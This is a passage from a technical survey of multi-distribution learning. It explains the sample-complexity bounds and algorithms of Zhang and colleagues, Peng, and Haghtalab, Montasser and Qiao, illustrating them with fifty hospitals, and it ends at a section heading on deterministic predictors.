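The algorithm maintains a weight for each hospital, a training set that only grows, and a recorded weight ŵ_i for each hospital, which determines how many of its records the training set holds. It also uses a fixed number T₁, of order (d + k)/ε² up to logarithms, or 60,000 in the running example. Each round has five steps:

1. Scale the hospitals' weights to sum to one. Call the result w_t.
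2. Check whether any hospital's weight is now at least twice its recorded weight. If so, raise every recorded weight that is below the current weight to the current weight, and draw new records until the training set holds n_i = T₁ŵ_i records from each hospital i, rounded up. If not, draw nothing.
3. Run ERM on the whole training set, counting each record from hospital i with weight w_t(i)/n_i. Call the result h_t.
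4. Draw fresh test records from every hospital. Hospital i supplies k times the highest weight it has had so far, rounded up. The average loss of h_t on these records is r̂_i, an estimate of L_i(h_t).
5. Multiply the weight of each hospital i by exp(ηr̂_i), as in Hedge.

After T rounds, where T is of order log(k/δ)/ε², the algorithm returns the randomised hypothesis that picks one of h_1, ..., h_T uniformly at random.

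The recorded weights start at zero, so the learner always draws training records in round 1. With fifty hospitals of equal weight, it draws 1,200 records from each. The table shows hospital 7 from that round on and assumes that no other hospital triggers step 2.

| Weight of hospital 7 | Recorded weight | Training records | Records divided by weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 1,200 | 60,000 |
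| 0.03 | 0.02 | 1,200 | 40,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 3,000 | 60,000 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 3,000 | 150,000 |

At 0.03 the weight has not yet doubled, so the learner uses the records it already has. At 0.05 it collects 1,800 more. When the weight falls back to 0.02, the records stay in the training set, but ERM gives each of them less weight. A recorded weight that starts at 0.02 can double at most five times before it would exceed 1. The learner therefore enlarges the training set at most 250 times after round 1, however many rounds it plays.

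The algorithm uses H only through one ERM call per round, in step 3, and the call only needs to return a hypothesis within ε/100 of the best on the weighted records. Learning theorists call such an algorithm oracle-efficient because it treats ERM as a given subroutine. The result settled another question of Awasthi and colleagues, who had asked how many samples a learner needs if it can access H only through ERM. This restriction increases the number of samples by at most logarithmic factors. However, ERM itself can be hard to compute. For example, finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is NP-hard when labels are noisy.

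### Why the same records can serve in every round

Reusing data is risky in this game because the learner ends up using the data with weights that the same data influenced. The usual bounds on the error of a sample average assume that the learner fixed the hypothesis and the weights before drawing the sample.

Zhang and colleagues get round this by proving that the estimates are accurate for all hypotheses and all weights at once. It then does not matter how the learner arrived at a particular choice. The estimate of the loss of h on the mixture with weights w is

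L̂(h, w) = Σ_i w_i × (average loss of h on the n_i records from hospital i).

For losses between 0 and 1, the variance of the estimate is at most Σ w_i²/n_i. Let m be the smallest value of n_i/w_i over all hospitals. Each term w_i²/n_i is at most w_i/m, and the weights sum to one, so the variance is at most 1/m. The estimate is about as reliable as an average over m records drawn from the mixture. A hospital with a weight of 0.02 needs few records because any error in its estimate is multiplied by 0.02.

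For one fixed h and w, the probability of an error above ε is at most about exp(−ε²m/2). To cover everything the learner might do, the proof multiplies this by the number of possibilities:

- The records can tell apart at most exp(Õ(d)) hypotheses, by the Sauer–Shelah lemma.
- A grid of exp(Õ(k)) weight vectors comes close to every possible w.
- There are at most exp(Õ(k)) combinations of sample sizes, since no n_i exceeds T₁.

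The list must include the sample sizes because the learner chooses them based on the data. The proof assumes that every hospital has T₁ records in a fixed order, of which the learner has read the first n_i. Only the records it reads count towards the sample complexity.

The overall probability of failure is then at most exp(Õ(d + k) − ε²m/2). This is small once n_i/w_i is at least about (d + k)/ε² for every hospital, up to logarithms. Step 2 guarantees this by drawing new samples whenever a weight reaches twice its recorded value, so n_i/w_i never falls below T₁/2. Allowing for every possible mixture adds k to d in the exponent, whereas a separate full-size training set for each hospital would multiply d by k.

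At the end of the run, the training set holds about T₁ times the sum of the recorded weights. A recorded weight never exceeds the highest weight the hospital has had, so this is at most

(d + k)/ε² × Σ_i max_t w_t(i),

up to logarithms. The test records cost about k per round times the same sum, and there are about 1/ε² rounds, so they fit within this expression too.

The sum of the highest weights is at least 1 and at most k. If all fifty hospitals kept equal weight throughout, the sum would be 1 and the training set would stay at 60,000 records. If each hospital in turn held nearly all the weight, the sum would be close to 50 and the learner would need 3 million training records, more than it would need to learn each hospital separately. In the three-hypothesis example, the weight on D_1 peaked at 0.90 and the weight on D_2 at 0.55, so the sum was 1.45. The result depends on showing that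 Hedge keeps this sum small for any k distributions.

### How long a weight takes to double

Zhang and colleagues prove that the sum is at most of order log⁸(k/(δε)). The easiest part of the proof concerns hospitals whose weight reaches 1/4. If there are more than eight hospitals, every weight starts below 1/8, so any weight that reaches 1/4 must climb from about 1/8 to 1/4 without dropping below 1/8. At most eight hospitals can have a weight of 1/8 or more at the same time, so if every climb takes at least ℓ rounds, at most 8T/ℓ hospitals can complete one in T rounds.

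The update rule alone gives a weak value for ℓ. Hedge multiplies a weight by at most e^η per round, so doubling takes at least 0.69/η rounds, which is of order 1/ε. Since T is of order 1/ε² up to logarithms, about 1/ε hospitals could then become heavy one after another. The proof improves on this by using the fact that h_t is close to the best hypothesis for the current mixture.

The argument is short if the losses are known exactly and the learner always plays the best response. Let M(w) be the lowest loss of any hypothesis in H on the mixture w, and let V be the largest value of M(w) over all mixtures. We compare the weights w_s in round s with the weights w_e in a later round e.

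- The total weight, before scaling, grows in each round by a factor of at most exp(ηV + η²). This follows from the bound used for Hedge's regret, because the adversary's payoff in round t is M(w_t), which is at most V.
- Every hypothesis that the learner chooses between the two rounds has a loss of at least M(w_s) on the old mixture w_s, because no hypothesis in H does better there.

A hospital's share of the weight grows when its own losses outpace the growth of the total. Averaging this growth over the hospitals, with the old weights, gives

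Σ_i w_s(i) ln(w_s(i)/w_e(i)) ≤ (e − s) × [η² + η(V − M(w_s))].

The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If one hospital's weight has risen from 1/8 to 1/4, the divergence is at least 0.048, whatever has happened to the other weights. If the old mixture was nearly as hard as possible, with M(w_s) within η of V, the right-hand side is at most 2η² per round, so the increase takes at least 0.024/η² rounds. Because η is proportional to ε, this is of order 1/ε², and only a logarithmic number of hospitals can ever reach a weight of 1/4.

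The weights can move faster when the current mixture is easy for the learner, so that M(w_s) is well below V. But the adversary cannot stay on easy mixtures for long. No randomised hypothesis has a worst-case loss below V, so Hedge's regret bound implies that

Σ_t (V − M(w_t)) ≤ (ln k)/η + ηT,

which is of order 1/ε up to logarithms. Zhang and colleagues cut each climb at the moments when the gap V − M(w_t) first falls below 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. At least one of the pieces must contain a fair share of the growth. From this they show that every climb either takes about 1/ε² rounds or uses up about 1/ε of the total gap, again up to logarithms. There is room for only a few climbs of either kind.

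With real data, noise in the loss estimates also moves the weights, which is the reason for the test sizes in step 4. One test record per hospital would be enough to bound the regret, because the bound requires only unbiased estimates. But if hospital 7 held nearly all the weight, the estimated loss of the mixture would then be as noisy as the loss on a single record. In step 4, the number of test records from each hospital is instead k times its highest weight so far. This keeps the variance of the estimated mixture loss to at most about 1/k in every round, too little to cause many spurious climbs.

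### Hospitals that rise together

A complete proof must also cover smaller weights. With 5,000 hospitals, the highest weights could in principle sum to 200 even if no weight ever exceeds 0.04.

If only about 1/p hospitals have a highest weight between 2p and 4p, they contribute at most about 4 to the sum, whatever p is. About log₂ k such ranges cover all weights from 1 down to 1/k, so the whole sum would be polylogarithmic. Hospitals whose weights never rise far above 1/k add little to the sum, because there are at most k of them.

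The argument for heavy hospitals gives a bound of about 1/p² hospitals, up to logarithms, rather than 1/p. When a weight doubles from p to 2p, the KL divergence may be only of order p, so the climb might take as few as p/ε² rounds. Up to 1/p hospitals can have a weight of p or more at the same time, and dividing as before gives 1/p². For p = 0.01 the bound is 10,000, which is twice the number of hospitals.

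This count is too pessimistic because it assumes that many hospitals gain weight at once and that each gains it quickly. Suppose the weights of 25 hospitals rise together from 0.01 to 0.02. Their joint weight rises from 0.25 to 0.50, which takes about 1/ε² rounds, just as it would for a single hospital with that weight. In general, m hospitals whose weights rise together from p to 2p need about mp/ε² rounds. If the weights rise one after another, each takes p/ε² rounds, and the total is again mp/ε². In both cases, at most about 1/p hospitals can double their weight from p to 2p in T rounds, up to logarithms.

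In general, climbs overlap only in part. Zhang and colleagues handle this by discarding most of the hospitals and keeping a subset whose climbs fit one of the simple patterns:

- They sort the climbs by duration into classes, such that durations within a class differ by at most a factor of two, and keep the largest class. There are only about log₂ T classes.
- They group climbs that share a common moment. By keeping every third group, they make sure that different groups do not overlap in time.
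- Within a group, every hospital makes at least half of its growth, on a logarithmic scale, either before or after the common moment. They keep whichever side has more hospitals and divide that stretch of time by repeated halving. Each hospital's growth is then spread over at most log₂ k pieces, so one piece must contain at least a 1/log₂ k share of it. Hospitals with the same piece form a subgroup that rises together.

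The surviving subgroups rise during separate periods, so the count above applies to them. They contain at least a fraction 1/(24 log₂ k (log₂ T + 1)) of the original hospitals, so a polylogarithmic bound on the number of survivors gives a polylogarithmic bound on the original number, with a few more logarithmic factors. Discarding hospitals, splitting their growth into pieces and splitting the gap into levels each introduces logarithmic factors. Multiplied by those from the regret bound, they give the eighth power of a logarithm.

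The full sample bound is of order

[d log(kd/ε) + k log(k/(δε))] / ε² × log⁸(k/(δε)).

This is consistent with Awasthi and colleagues' proposition about hard sequences of distributions, because Hedge cannot produce such a sequence against a learner that responds well.

### Peng's recursive elimination

Peng does not track the weights. He also uses Hedge to choose mixtures of hospitals, but he reduces the number of rounds, whereas Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of samples each round needs.

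Hedge's regret is proportional to the range of the losses in a round, which Peng calls the width. If the losses at all fifty hospitals lie in an interval of length B, Hedge needs on the order of B² ln k/ε² rounds, compared with ln k/ε² when they can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. So in each round the learner should choose a hypothesis that does about equally well at every hospital.

The basic algorithm, which draws fresh data in each round, needs about (d + k)/ε⁴ records to reach accuracy ε. At the coarser accuracy √ε, it needs only (d + k)/ε² and returns a hypothesis whose loss is at most OPT + √ε at every hospital. Peng also raises every loss below OPT − √ε to that value before passing it to Hedge, so the losses Hedge receives lie in a range of width about 2√ε.

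However, raising low losses can push the average above OPT. Take OPT = 0.50 and ε = 0.01, so that √ε = 0.10. Suppose a hypothesis has a loss of 0 at hospitals that hold 20% of the weight and 0.60 at the rest. Its average loss is 0.48, which is below OPT. Raising the zeros to OPT − √ε = 0.40 increases the average to 0.56, and the guarantee for the final predictor would fail.

Peng therefore filters H before calling the coarse learner, removing every hypothesis whose average loss is clearly above OPT on some set of hospitals with at least half of the weight. This removes the hypothesis in the example, whose average loss is 0.60 on hospitals with 80% of the weight. The filter keeps the best compromise in H because its loss is at most OPT at every hospital.

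Raising low losses does no harm for the survivors. If more than half of the weight lies on hospitals with losses below OPT − √ε, their low losses offset those of the others, which are at most OPT + √ε. Otherwise, the losses in the worse half are unchanged and average at most OPT plus a multiple of ε, and those in the better half are no higher. The filter needs (d + k)/ε² records up to logarithmic factors, where the k arises because the test must be accurate on all 2^k sets of hospitals.

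Each round still costs about (d + k)/ε², but the number of rounds falls from 1/ε² to 1/ε, so the total is (d + k)/ε³. Peng then uses this improved algorithm as the coarse learner in a new one, with accuracy ε^(2/3), which brings the total down to (d + k)/ε^(8/3). With r levels, it is

(d + k)/ε^(2 + 2/r),

times a factor of about (ln k)^(2r). For fifty hospitals, every extra level multiplies the bound by 15. When ε is 0.05, going from one level to two divides the power of 1/ε by 20, but a third level divides it by only 2.7. The recursion therefore has to stop at a depth that depends on k and ε. What remains is the factor (k/ε)^o(1) in Peng's theorem. It grows more slowly than any fixed power of k/ε, but it can grow faster than any power of the logarithm.

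The filter and the step that raises low losses both require knowing OPT to within ε. Peng first tries all 1/ε candidate values, twenty in the running example, and keeps the predictor that performs best in testing. To avoid running the algorithm at full accuracy for every candidate, he narrows the range with a coarse run and repeats.

His method is much harder to compute. In each round, the filter checks every hypothesis in a finite cover against every set of hospitals with at least half of the weight. With fifty hospitals there are about 10¹⁵ such sets, and an ERM subroutine does not help. Peng notes that the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues is oracle-efficient and has the smaller extra factor.

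### The bounds compared

The table lists the agnostic bounds in order of appearance, without logarithms or constants. The last column is for a larger problem, with d = k = 5,000 and the same ε of 0.05.

| Result | Order of the total | Running example | d = k = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn each hospital separately | dk/ε² | 2,000,000 | 10 billion |
| Haghtalab and colleagues, 2022, finite class of 2^d hypotheses | (log\|H\| + k)/ε² | 60,000 | 4 million |
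| Haghtalab and colleagues, 2022, with a cover | (d + k)/ε² + dk/ε | 160,000 | 504 million |
| Awasthi and colleagues, 2023 | d/ε⁴ + k/ε² | 16,020,000 | 802 million |
| Peng, two levels | (d + k)/ε³ | 1,200,000 | 80 million |
| Peng, full recursion | (d + k)/ε² × (k/ε)^o(1) | 60,000 × extra factor | 4 million × extra factor |
| Zhang and colleagues | (d + k)/ε² | 60,000 | 4 million |
| Lower bound | (d + k)/ε² | 60,000 | 4 million |

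The cover method's bound is less than three times the new bound in the running example, but 126 times the new bound in the larger problem. Zhang and colleagues call the difference a burn-in cost. The cover method matches the lower bound only once the total number of records exceeds about d²k²/(d + k), which is 167,000 in the running example and more than 60 billion in the larger problem.

### What the constants imply

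The figure of 60,000 is a poor guide to what the algorithm would need in practice. Zhang and colleagues set the number of rounds to 20,000 ln(k/δ)/ε². For ε = 0.05, k = 50 and δ = 0.05, this is about 55 million rounds, and the learner needs a test record from every hospital in each one. The proof that the output is ε-optimal uses a larger logarithm, which would raise the number of rounds to about 245 million. The stated value of T₁ is about 35 trillion, so the learner would have to collect 700 billion training records from each hospital in round 1.

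The proved bound on the sum of the highest weights has a leading constant of 2 × 10⁸ multiplying the eight logarithmic factors. In the running example, the bound is about 4 × 10¹⁷, although the sum cannot exceed 50. With these constants, the bound improves on the trivial one only when there are more than about 10²¹ hospitals.

The theorem therefore concerns growth rates. It shows that the number of distributions contributes an additive term to the required sample size, up to logarithmic factors, but not that this algorithm would need fewer samples than separate learning for fifty hospitals. Smaller constants might well suffice, as they did in the 2018 experiments for the realizable case, but the paper contains no experiments to test this.

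Zhang and colleagues leave improving the logarithmic factors as an open problem. The eighth power of the logarithm carries over to a later paper, *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, which builds an algorithm with fewer rounds of data collection and has log⁸(k/ε) in its bound on the number of rounds. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (Chicheng Zhang, 2025) proves a bound that varies smoothly between the realizable and agnostic rates, depending on the problem.

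### Real-valued predictors and several losses

The VC dimension applies to hypotheses that output 0 or 1. For predictors with real-valued outputs, such as risk scores, Zhang and colleagues replace it with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random noise. Each of n records gets a sign of +1 or −1 by a fair coin toss, and each hypothesis has an average, over the records, of sign times loss. The Rademacher complexity is the expected value of the largest such average in the class. For a class of VC dimension d, it is at most of order √(d/n), up to a logarithmic factor.

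The extended algorithm needs a known bound C_n on this complexity that holds for every mixture of the k distributions. Its total number of samples, up to logarithmic factors, is k/ε² plus the smallest n for which C_n is below a small constant times ε. For a VC class, this total is again (d + k)/ε². For linear predictors with bounded coefficients and inputs, and a loss that does not change too abruptly, C_n is of order 1/√n however many measurements the predictor uses. The total is then about k/ε².

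Bounding the complexity at each hospital separately would not be enough, because it can be larger on a mixture of hospitals. Suppose each of 50 hospitals has 100 scans that occur nowhere else, and H contains every labelling of all 5,000 scans. The complexity is then of order √(100/n) at a single hospital but √(5,000/n) on the uniform mixture.

The extended algorithm runs ERM on only some of its stored records, to keep the training data close to a sample from the current mixture. The number of records it takes from each hospital is roughly proportional to that hospital's current weight.

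The other extension covers several loss functions. Hospitals might want to limit missed diagnoses and false alarms separately, for example. With R losses, the objective becomes the largest expected loss over all pairs of a hospital and a loss function, and Hedge keeps a weight for each pair. Treating each pair as a distribution of its own would require about (d + kR)/ε² samples. But one patient record serves to evaluate all R losses, and Zhang and colleagues use this to prove a bound of

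(d + k log R) × min{log R, k} / ε²,

up to further logarithms. For 1,000 loss functions in the running example, this is about 1.2 million records, compared with 20 million for treating the pairs separately.

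## How many rounds of data collection are needed

Sample complexity measures how many records a learner needs, but not how long it waits for them. A learner that samples on demand has to see one batch before choosing the next, so it cannot collect the batches in parallel. If doctors need a week to label each batch of scans, a method with four rounds takes a month and a method with 1,500 rounds takes almost thirty years, even if both use the same number of records.

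The earlier algorithms need very different numbers of rounds. Learn, test and drop needs only about log₂ k. It can request the training and test records of a round together, because the number of test records does not depend on the network they will test. The agnostic algorithm of Zhang and colleagues needs about (ln k)/ε² rounds, or 1,600 in the running example, ignoring constants. The 2022 algorithm for finite classes draws two records at a time, so it has about half as many rounds as records. A learner with a single round has to fix all its sample sizes in advance and cannot avoid the full factor of k in the total number of records.

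Nika Haghtalab, Omar Montasser and Mingda Qiao studied the range between these extremes in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (NeurIPS 2025).

### Boosting over hospitals

Their algorithm for the realizable case is a form of AdaBoost, a standard method for combining many mediocre classifiers into a good one. AdaBoost gives more weight to the examples that the latest classifier got wrong. Their version weights whole hospitals instead of examples, giving more weight to those where the latest network fails.

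The learner fixes the number of rounds r in advance and derives from it a number p, the share of the weight at which a network may fail. All hospitals start with equal weight. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw a training sample from the mixture with the current weights and train a network on it. The sample is large enough that the hospitals where the network fails hold at most a share p of the weight.
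2. Test the network on fresh records from every hospital.
3. Multiply a hospital's weight by e^α if the network failed there and by e^(−α) if it passed, where α = ½ ln((1 − p)/p). Scale the weights to sum to one.

After r rounds the learner returns the majority vote of the r networks.

The 2018 algorithms that double weights work in much the same way, but they keep the failure share fixed and need at least about log k rounds. The new algorithm can use fewer rounds because it makes this share, p, smaller. By Markov's inequality, step 1 needs an average error of order pε, which takes about d/(pε) records.

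To see how small p has to be, start every weight at 1 and leave out the scaling. In each round the total weight changes by a factor of at most

(1 − p)e^(−α) + pe^α = 2√(p(1 − p)),

so after r rounds it is at most k(4p(1 − p))^(r/2). If at least half of the networks failed at some hospital, its weight rose at least as often as it fell, so it is still at least 1. Once the bound on the total is below 1, no such hospital can exist. This requires p to be about k^(−2/r)/4, and the whole algorithm needs on the order of

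k^(2/r) · d/ε + k/ε

records, up to logarithmic factors.

With four rounds and fifty hospitals, p is 3.7%, and a failure multiplies a hospital's weight by 26 relative to hospitals where the network passed. The table shows the worst case, in which each network fails at as many hospitals as the weights allow.

| Round | Weight of a hospital with no failures so far | Most new failures | Weight of a hospital with one failure, after the round |
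|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1 | 35% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 2 | 21% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 4 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 8 | 6% |

No hospital can have two failures, because a hospital with one failure holds at least 12% of the weight when the next network is trained, far above 3.7%. So at each hospital, at least three of the four networks are good. By the earlier argument for majority votes, the vote's error is at most three times the largest error of a good network, even if we count ties as errors.

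The next table gives the bound for different numbers of rounds, without constants or logarithms:

| Rounds | Running example | d = k = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 500 million |
| 3 | 28,000 | 29 million |
| 4 | 15,000 | 7.2 million |
| 5 | 11,000 | 3.1 million |
| about log₂ k | 3,000 | 200,000 |

The last row leaves out the factor k^(2/r), which equals 4 for every k when r = log₂ k. With two rounds the factor is k, so the bound is no better than with one round.

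As before, the constants are too large for the method to save training records with fifty hospitals. To allow for errors in the tests and for the vote, the learner must train each of the four networks to an average error of about ε/330. The four rounds then require about 1,300 × d/ε records, while learning each hospital separately requires 50 × d/ε. With these constants, the four-round method uses fewer training records than separate learning only if there are more than about 37,000 hospitals.

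An older form of boosting, published by Robert Schapire in 1990, achieves the four-round bound in three rounds. The learner trains the second network on a mixture split equally between hospitals where the first network passed and those where it failed. It trains the third on the hospitals where exactly one of the first two failed. If each network fails on at most a share p of its own mixture, the hospitals where at least two of the three fail make up at most 3p² − 2p³ of the original mixture. With p = 1/√(4k), this is less than 1/k, the weight of a single hospital, so at least two of the three networks pass at every hospital. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao conclude that three rounds are enough with about d√k/ε + k/ε records.

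The 2 in the exponent of k^(2/r) comes from the vote, which can be wrong at a hospital if half of the networks fail there. Personalised learning fails at a hospital only if every network fails there, so learn, test and drop can work with p = k^(−1/r). For fifty hospitals and two rounds, p is 14%. The first network leaves at most seven hospitals without a good classifier, and the learner trains a separate classifier for each of them in the second round. This again takes about d√k/ε + k/ε, or 15,000 records, but in two rounds instead of the three needed for a shared predictor.

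### Several levels of difficulty

Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao also prove that for some classes every r-round learner needs at least on the order of

dk^(1/r) / (r ε log² k)

records. The theorem requires d to be at least of order k log k, so it does not cover the running example. It implies that a learner needs at least about log k/log log k rounds to come within logarithmic factors of (d + k)/ε when ε is constant. Learn, test and drop, with about log k rounds, is therefore close to the best possible.

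Two rounds are enough to solve the rare-scan instance for fixed sample sizes, so it is too easy for this purpose. The new instance has more levels of difficulty, and a small sample is not enough to tell a hard hospital from a very hard one.

Suppose there are 10,000 hospitals and each scan is a string of 300,000 bits. A hypothesis selects some bit positions and predicts 1 if an odd number of the selected bits are 1. The class of all such hypotheses has VC dimension 300,000. We choose the true hypothesis at random.

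If we add two strings bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, the label of the sum is the sum of the two labels. A learner that has seen some labelled strings can therefore work out the label of any sum of those strings. To the learner, the label of any other string is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

Each hospital has its own m independent strings (none is a sum of others), and its patients' scans are random sums of these strings. We call m the hospital's difficulty. If the learner's records include only m − 1 independent strings, it has to guess for half of the patients, so its error is 25%. With about m + 20 records, the chance of falling short is one in a million. We choose the strings so that records from one hospital do not help with any other.

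The hospitals have three levels of difficulty, and the learner does not know which hospital has which:

- one hospital of difficulty 100,000
- 100 hospitals of difficulty 1,000
- 9,899 hospitals of difficulty 10

With three rounds, the learner first draws 30 records from every hospital. At the easy hospitals, these 30 strings are sums of only ten independent strings, so the learner recognises these hospitals as easy and has already learned them. In the second round, it draws 1,020 records from each of the other 101 hospitals, which is enough to identify and learn all but one. In the third round, it draws about 100,000 records from the last hospital. The total is about 500,000 records.

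A two-round learner has to skip one of these steps. If it starts with 30 records from each hospital, it still has 101 candidates for the hardest and has to draw 100,000 records from each. Or it can start with 1,020 records from each of the 10,000 hospitals, which leaves only the hardest for the second round. Either way it draws more than 10 million records in total. Starting with 500 records from each hospital would be no better than 30, because 500 random strings are almost certainly independent at both of the higher levels. A one-round learner has to draw a billion records.

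| Rounds | Records from each hospital, by round | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,020 from all 10,000 | 1 billion |
| 2 | 30 from all, then 100,020 from 101 | 10.4 million |
| 2 | 1,020 from all, then 100,020 from one | 10.3 million |
| 3 | 30 from all, 1,020 from 101, then 100,020 from one | 500,000 |

The general version has r + 1 levels. Each level is k^(1/r) times as difficult as the one below it and has fewer hospitals by the same factor, so every level needs about the same total number of records. A learner with r + 1 rounds can handle one level per round. A learner with r rounds has to handle two levels together at some point, so it must draw enough records for the harder level from every hospital at the easier one, which takes k^(1/r) times as many records.

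The full proof must also cover learners that mix these strategies. Like Blum and colleagues' proof for the logarithmic overhead, it hides one real distribution among k − 1 simulated ones. It uses only the learner's predictions on the real distribution, so it also applies to personalised learning, where the upper and lower bounds both grow as k^(1/r), up to logarithmic factors. For a single shared predictor, the exponent lies somewhere between 1/r and 2/r.

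The construction uses a constant ε. To obtain the factor 1/ε, Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao mix each distribution with a scan that every hypothesis labels 0, so that only a fraction of order ε of the records is informative.

### Fewer rounds in the agnostic case

In the agnostic algorithms, Hedge updates the weights once per iteration of the game, but an iteration need not be a round of data collection. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm enlarges its training set only occasionally, but it still collects data in every iteration because it needs fresh test records each time.

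LazyHedge, the new algorithm, removes this need by drawing test records in advance. It keeps a cap for each hospital, which determines how many of that hospital's records it holds. As long as the weights stay within the caps, it draws no new records. When a weight exceeds its cap, LazyHedge resets each hospital's cap to a constant multiple of that hospital's highest weight so far. It then enlarges the training set and sets aside a separate batch of test records for every remaining iteration. Each batch still counts as fresh in its iteration because the algorithm has not used it before.

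The total number of samples is still of order (d + k)/ε², up to logarithmic factors. If each new cap is twice the highest weight so far, the earlier algorithm's limit of 250 enlargements for fifty hospitals still applies, so 251 rounds are enough. In general, the number of rounds is of order k log k. Halving ε quadruples the number of iterations but does not change this bound.

A second version of LazyHedge tolerates larger changes in the weights. With caps c_1, ..., c_k, it draws new records only when

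Σ w_i²/c_i > 1.

This sum is proportional to the bound on the variance of the estimated mixture loss, which the proof must control. Suppose all fifty hospitals have a cap of 4%. Under the first rule, hospital 7 triggers an update as soon as its weight exceeds 4%. Under the second rule, its weight can rise to 16% before triggering an update if the other 49 hospitals share the remaining weight equally.

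The number of rounds is then of order √k, up to logarithmic factors. A hospital that starts with a weight of 1/k can trigger an update by itself only when its weight reaches about 1/√k. Zhang and colleagues proved that the hospitals' highest weights sum to at most a power of a logarithm, so only about √k hospitals can reach that weight, again up to logarithmic factors. Smaller increases can trigger an update only in combination, and a separate argument shows that there are also at most about √k such updates.

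For fifty hospitals, √k is about 7, compared with 1,600 rounds for the earlier algorithm. But the figure of 7 leaves out the bound's factor of log⁸(k/ε). With natural logarithms and all constants set to 1, √k log⁸(k/ε) is smaller than k log k only when there are more than about 10²⁵ hospitals, so k log k is the better guarantee at any realistic size.

### Optimisation via on-demand sampling

Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao derive from this method an abstract problem they call optimisation via on-demand sampling (OODS). The task is to find weights w that bring an unknown concave function f(w) to within ε of its maximum, and the problem involves no records or hypotheses.

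In each round the algorithm sets a cap for each of the k coordinates, which it can't lower later. It can then query the value and gradient of f at any number of points in the region the caps allow. As in LazyHedge, this region can be a box, where every weight stays below its cap, or an ellipsoid, where Σ w_i²/c_i is at most 1. The final sum of the caps, s, represents the number of records.

In multi-distribution learning, f(w) is the lowest loss that any hypothesis in H has on the mixture with weights w. It is concave because it is a minimum of linear functions of w. Querying its value and slope at w corresponds to running ERM on that mixture and measuring the resulting hypothesis's loss on each distribution. Setting every cap to 1 makes all mixtures accessible in one round, but then s = k, which corresponds to learning each distribution separately.

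LazyHedge solves the problem in k/s rounds for boxes and √(k/s) for ellipsoids, up to logarithmic factors. When ε is at most 1/(2k), every algorithm needs at least on the order of √(k/s) rounds for boxes and (k/s)^(1/4) for ellipsoids. When ε is exponentially small in k, these lower bounds rise to k/s and √(k/s), which match LazyHedge up to logarithmic factors.

The hard function for the first pair of bounds hides m of the k coordinates in a random order i_1, ..., i_m:

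f(w) = min_j (w_{i_j} + j/m²).

With equal weights the first term is the smallest, so the slope reveals only i_1. The algorithm can find i_2 only after raising the weight on i_1 above 1/m², and so on for the later coordinates. To get close to the maximum, it must put substantial weight on at least half of the hidden coordinates.

The algorithm could try to use fewer rounds by raising many caps at once. With k = 40,000, m = 50 and s = 4, at most 10,000 caps can exceed 1/m² = 0.0004, so each further hidden coordinate is among them with a probability of only about a quarter. On average, the algorithm finds fewer than two new hidden coordinates per round. The number of rounds must therefore grow in proportion to m, which can be as large as about ½√(k/s) before guessing becomes effective.

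### What the lower bound leaves open

This result applies only to algorithms that use their records solely to run ERM on accessible mixtures and estimate the losses of the resulting hypotheses, and that also find a nearly hardest mixture. The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues has both properties. A learner that looks at individual records may obtain more information than the value and slope of f. Extending the bound to all learners would require constructing k data distributions that behave like the hard function and proving that a learner can obtain nothing more from the records.

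For fifty hospitals, the theorem's condition on ε requires ε to be at most 0.01, so the theorem again does not cover the running example. For a fixed ε, no lower bound polynomial in k can hold, because ordinary Hedge needs only about log k iterations.

Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao suggest that the lower bound might not apply to Peng's recursive algorithm, because the algorithm uses its records to remove hypotheses from H. In its present form it needs (log k)^O(log(1/ε)) rounds, which grows faster than any fixed power of log(k/ε).

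The difficulty seems specific to a single shared predictor. The personalised agnostic algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues caps each active hospital's weight in any mixture at twice its equal share. One batch of about (d + k)/ε² records, drawn equally from the active hospitals, therefore covers every allowed mixture, and the learner can run the whole game on stored data. At least half of the remaining hospitals leave after each batch, so about log₂ k rounds should be enough. Hanashiro and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of halving in a setting with bounded label noise and a separate classifier for each source, and prove that ⌈log₂ k⌉ rounds suffice.

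Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao ask whether an agnostic learner can find one shared predictor using about (d + k)/ε² records and a number of rounds that is only a power of log(k/ε). This question appears to be open as of early December 2026. The realizable lower bound also applies to agnostic learners, so they need at least about log k/log log k rounds when ε is constant.

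## The price of a single deterministic predictor

The agnostic algorithms that need only about (d + k)/ε² records all return a randomised hypothesis π, whether they use many rounds or few. Their guarantee holds only if the software randomly draws a new network for each patient, so the same scan can lead to two different diagnoses. In *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, Noarov and Roth (2026) object that such predictors are harder to audit and reproduce, and that two identical people can receive different predictions purely by chance.

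### Drawing one network for everyone

Drawing a single network from π and installing it at all fifty hospitals may not solve the problem, because the guarantee covers only the average over draws at each hospital, and every possible draw may be bad at some hospital. In the fifty-hypothesis example of Larsen and colleagues, the uniform mix errs on 2% of patients at every hospital, but each single hypothesis is wrong about every patient at one hospital.

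In general, Markov's inequality implies that the drawn network's error at any one hospital exceeds 2k times its expected value with probability at most 1/(2k). Adding these probabilities over the k hospitals shows that the network's worst-case loss is at most 2k(OPT + ε) with probability at least 1/2. For fifty hospitals the factor is 100, so the bound is useless once OPT + ε reaches 1%. The factor of 2k cannot be improved by more than a constant, because the error in the example rises from 1/k to 1.

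A majority vote over the fifty hypotheses is always right in this example, since only one of them is wrong about any given scan. In general, a vote is wrong about a patient only if hypotheses with at least half of the weight in π are wrong, so its error is at most twice that of π. The factor of two matters little when OPT = 0, but when OPT is 0.40 it allows errors of about 80%. For example, suppose 51 of 100 networks misdiagnose the same 78% of a hospital's patients, and all 100 are right about the others. A randomly drawn network errs on about 40% of the hospital's patients on average, but the vote errs on 78%.

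### Returning a member of the class

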